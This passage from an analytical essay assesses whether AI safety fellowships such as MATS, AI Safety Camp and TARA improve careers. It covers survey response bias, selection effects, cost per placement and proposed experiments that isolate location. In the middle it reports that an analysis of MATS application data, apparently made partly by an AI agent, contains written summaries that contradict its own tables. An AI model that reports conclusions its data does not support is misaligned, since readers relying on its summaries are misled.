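Many of the figures come from surveys, and people with good news are more likely to reply. Of about 157 MATS alumni, 72 (46%) answered its 2024 survey, and 56 of those (78%) worked on alignment. The rate among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the other 85 worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did.

If a share *r* of people reply and a share *p* of those report success, the true rate lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The range is as wide as the share who didn't reply, so surveying more people narrows it only if a larger proportion of them answer.

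| Survey | Among respondents | If nobody else succeeded | If everybody else did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS 2024: works on alignment | 56 of 72 (78%) | 36% | 90% |
| AI Safety Camp: the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 (17%) | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | 92% |
| AI Safety Camp: works on AI safety, including side projects | 17 of 24 (71%) | 17 of 249 (7%) | 97% |
| TARA 2025: fellowship or role | 9 of 15 (60%) | 9 of 21 admitted (43%) | 71% |

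If every alumnus who didn't answer a survey had left the field, TARA would do better than MATS. That is unlikely to be true of MATS alumni, so this is no reason to prefer TARA, but it shows that the headline figures of 78% and 60% establish little on their own. AI Safety Camp's ranges are so wide that we can learn almost nothing about its typical participant from the survey. None of these ranges account for chance, which matters a lot in a group of 21.

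MATS's 2025 survey is harder to use. It had 123 respondents, and MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 program, so probably little more than a quarter of alumni replied. MATS recommends reading the results as an upper bound. Its table of employers implies that about 81% of respondents worked at frontier labs and 95% at AI safety organizations. Either the categories overlap heavily or the table contains a mistake, and the 81% is hard to reconcile with Clay's finding that most fellows went to nonprofits. The 81% figure is therefore not reliable evidence that training near the labs leads to jobs there.

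For most programs, readers can't calculate a range. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programs and found only two that published a response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters also noticed that the strongest claims tend to appear in the weakest documents. For example, the 90% figure from LASR Labs appears only in recruitment posts.

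### How strong is the selection effect?

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for about 120 places in summer 2026. Of these, 1,991 passed the first screen, 804 went on to apply to particular mentors, and mentors ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Suppose 6% of the applicants, or 132 people, would have found work in AI safety without any fellowship. That is enough people to take every offer. If MATS had picked only them, it could report a placement rate of 100% without having changed anyone's career. No selection process is that accurate, but MATS's process favors people who already resemble AI safety researchers. For empirical research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. Applicants whose experience was only distantly related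 to the streams they wanted kept 60% of their research score.

SPAR's applicants have less research experience than MATS's, so the programs' fairly close acceptance rates, about 8% and 6%, don't make their fellows similar. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of MATS applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. People who keep trying to get into the field are probably more likely to end up in it.

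Applicants' records before MATS also help predict what they did afterward. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, a model based on their applications would identify the one who published 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% by chance. The true figures are probably lower, because MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it. The groups were also small, and for a cohort of 26 the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 94%. In the two newest cohorts, the best single predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record. So alumni would probably have written some of their papers without MATS, though perhaps later or on another subject.

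These selection figures come from an analysis that lists no author or publisher and has its own website, separate from MATS's main one. It is dated May 10, 2026, and uses MATS's internal application records to help design the autumn selection process. A remark about saving a form error "to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did at least some of the work. Its summaries are sometimes wrong. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but the table beside that description shows the share falling from 44% to 35%. The simple counts of applicants and offers are probably reliable, but the written conclusions need checking against the tables.

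Fellows' own views give mixed evidence of how much MATS helped them. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" can mean a wide range of likelihoods. And 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most important number in MATS's report, because people that motivated are also the most likely to have entered the field another way. But someone willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor before anyone will hire them.

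Selection can also be useful in itself. One commenter on the audit pointed out that employers can use admission to a competitive program to decide whom to interview, which saves them time. If this is much of a fellowship's value, a remote program with equally strict admissions and equally trusted mentors could provide it too.

### What does a placement cost?

MATS and Astra spend far more per person than the remote and regional programs do. The published figures leave out different expenses, so they are not full costs.

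| Program | Published cost per person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $27,000 ($15,000 stipend, $12,000 computing) | Housing, meals, travel, offices, staff |
| Astra, empirical research | About $117,000 ($42,000 stipend, $75,000 computing) | Offices, meals, staff |
| TARA, 2025 | A$899 (roughly US$600) | Venues, organizers' time |
| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | Not stated |

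Computing accounts for most of the cost difference between Astra and MATS. Astra lasts five months and budgets about $15,000 a month for each empirical fellow's computing, while MATS budgeted $8,000 a month in autumn 2026. Fellows may not spend the full budget. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* implied that adding one person to a MATS cohort cost $20,000 to $25,000. That estimate is probably out of date, because it is less than the combined stipend and computing budget for summer 2026.

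TARA's A$899 is so low partly because its offices in Sydney and Melbourne were free and its organizers were volunteers or funded by other grants. TARA spent A$18,880 in total, and each additional participant would have cost A$382 until it needed another teaching assistant. One of its organizers estimated that even with paid organizers, the model would be 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship.

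Cost per placement depends almost entirely on which placements count. MATS's $27,000 per fellow becomes about $34,000 per placement at an 80% placement rate, and $75,000 at the pessimistic 36%. If only one fellow in five found work in AI safety because of MATS, it would be $135,000. Arb's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher from AI Safety Camp should be compared with that last figure, because Arb tried to count only people who would not have become researchers otherwise. It assumed that 5% to 10% of about 100 participants would become researchers because of the camp, and that a camp cost between $60,000 and $300,000. Combining the most and least favorable assumptions widens the range to $6,000 to $60,000.

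Cost per placement is even more misleading when one program feeds another. Suppose a Saturday course trains 20 people for $1,000 each, and four of them go on to a fellowship in Berkeley that costs $40,000 each. Three of the four get jobs. The course can report three placements at about $6,700 each, and the fellowship can report the same three at about $53,000 each. Together, the two programs spent $180,000 on three jobs, or $60,000 per job. A donor who compared the two reports might close the fellowship and give the money to the course, whose graduates would then have no fellowship to go on to. Closing the course would also be a mistake if the fellowship couldn't find equally good people elsewhere.

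TARA presents itself as this kind of feeder, and some SPAR fellows go on to MATS. To decide whether Berkeley is worth the money, a funder would instead need to compare the extra cost of bringing a fellow there with how much being there improves that fellow's prospects. MATS could easily calculate the extra cost, which is mostly housing and travel, but nobody has measured the improvement.

### Which studies would isolate location?

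None of the 17 programs in the audit had published a comparison group, let alone one designed to test location. Thomas-Walters proposes that programs start by comparing applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it, checking how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. This is called a regression discontinuity design. It works if applicants near the cutoff are so similar that the main difference between the groups is the program.

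MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that fine distinctions among its top applicants are largely guesswork. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. Of the two who turned out strongest, one had at first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

The study would be cheap, since programs already have the scores and many careers are visible on LinkedIn. (Thomas-Walters notes that programs would need applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data this way.) It would have several problems at MATS, however:

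- MATS has no single cutoff. Its scoring formula decided who could apply to mentors, but applicants who had only just got that far almost never received an offer. The 63 people on the waiting list are a better comparison group.
- The numbers are small. With 126 offers and 63 people waiting, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points, for example between 80% and 60%. Thomas-Walters suggests combining data from several programs.
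- Rejected applicants try again. If 20% of the waiting list got in the following year, a true effect of 12.5 points would look like 10. Others would join a different fellowship, and the study would then partly compare MATS with its competitors.

Some commenters objected that the study would reveal little about the best fellows. One who has worked with ML4Good said that a bootcamp for 15 people exists mostly for the top three, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined and have no near equivalents among the rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters, replying to another commenter with a similar concern, argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a job in AI safety without the program.

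The more serious limitation is that following near misses removes *S* but not *F*. Such a study would measure the effect of MATS as a whole on a borderline applicant, including the mentor, the money and the city. Comparing the result with one from the same study at SPAR would still not separate the effect of location from the effects of hours and pay.

Random assignment between sites would solve this. MATS could choose its fellows and match them with mentors as usual, then draw lots to assign them to Berkeley, London or home. Everyone would have the same stipend, hours and research manager. To reliably detect a difference between 80% and 70%, the study would need about 290 people in each group. Comparing Berkeley with remote work would take nearly 600 fellows, or five cohorts the size of the one in summer 2026. At three cohorts a year, recruitment would take under two years, and the results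 would come later. It would actually take longer, because many fellows and mentors would refuse to leave the choice to chance.

In the comments on the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued against a related idea, a lottery for admission. He said that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, that advanced AI may be only a few years away, and that results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery that could leave a mentor with a weaker fellow, but they apply much less to a lottery for desks, since every mentor would keep the fellow they had picked. MATS could also limit the desk lottery to pairs who were happy with either arrangement, though the result might then not apply to pairs who strongly want to be together.

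Visa refusals come close to a natural version of this experiment. They keep some fellows from going to Berkeley for reasons unrelated to ability, and a study could compare these fellows with those who got visas. But MATS says it can probably host them in London, so the comparison would often be between two hubs. Someone who can't get a visa for a fellowship may not get one for a job in San Francisco either, so a lower placement rate could result from visa restrictions rather than from missing the summer in Berkeley. It would be fairer to compare publications or mentors' ratings, and to compare fellows with others of the same nationality who came before the rules tightened in January 2026. Each cohort may include only a handful of fellows who were refused visas.

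Even a well-run experiment wouldn't show whether a placement adds to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that it does so only if the employer couldn't have hired someone equally good. If a fellow in Berkeley gets a job at Redwood that would otherwise have gone to an equally good fellow in Nairobi, location has greatly affected two careers without changing how much safety research gets done. Testing for this means asking employers who else was on the shortlist, and no program in the audit had published an answer.

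Kidd said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results, and that MATS is preparing a new impact analysis of its own. In response to the audit, ML4Good published an assessment of its bootcamps that includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It plans to add a comparison group with its next cohort.
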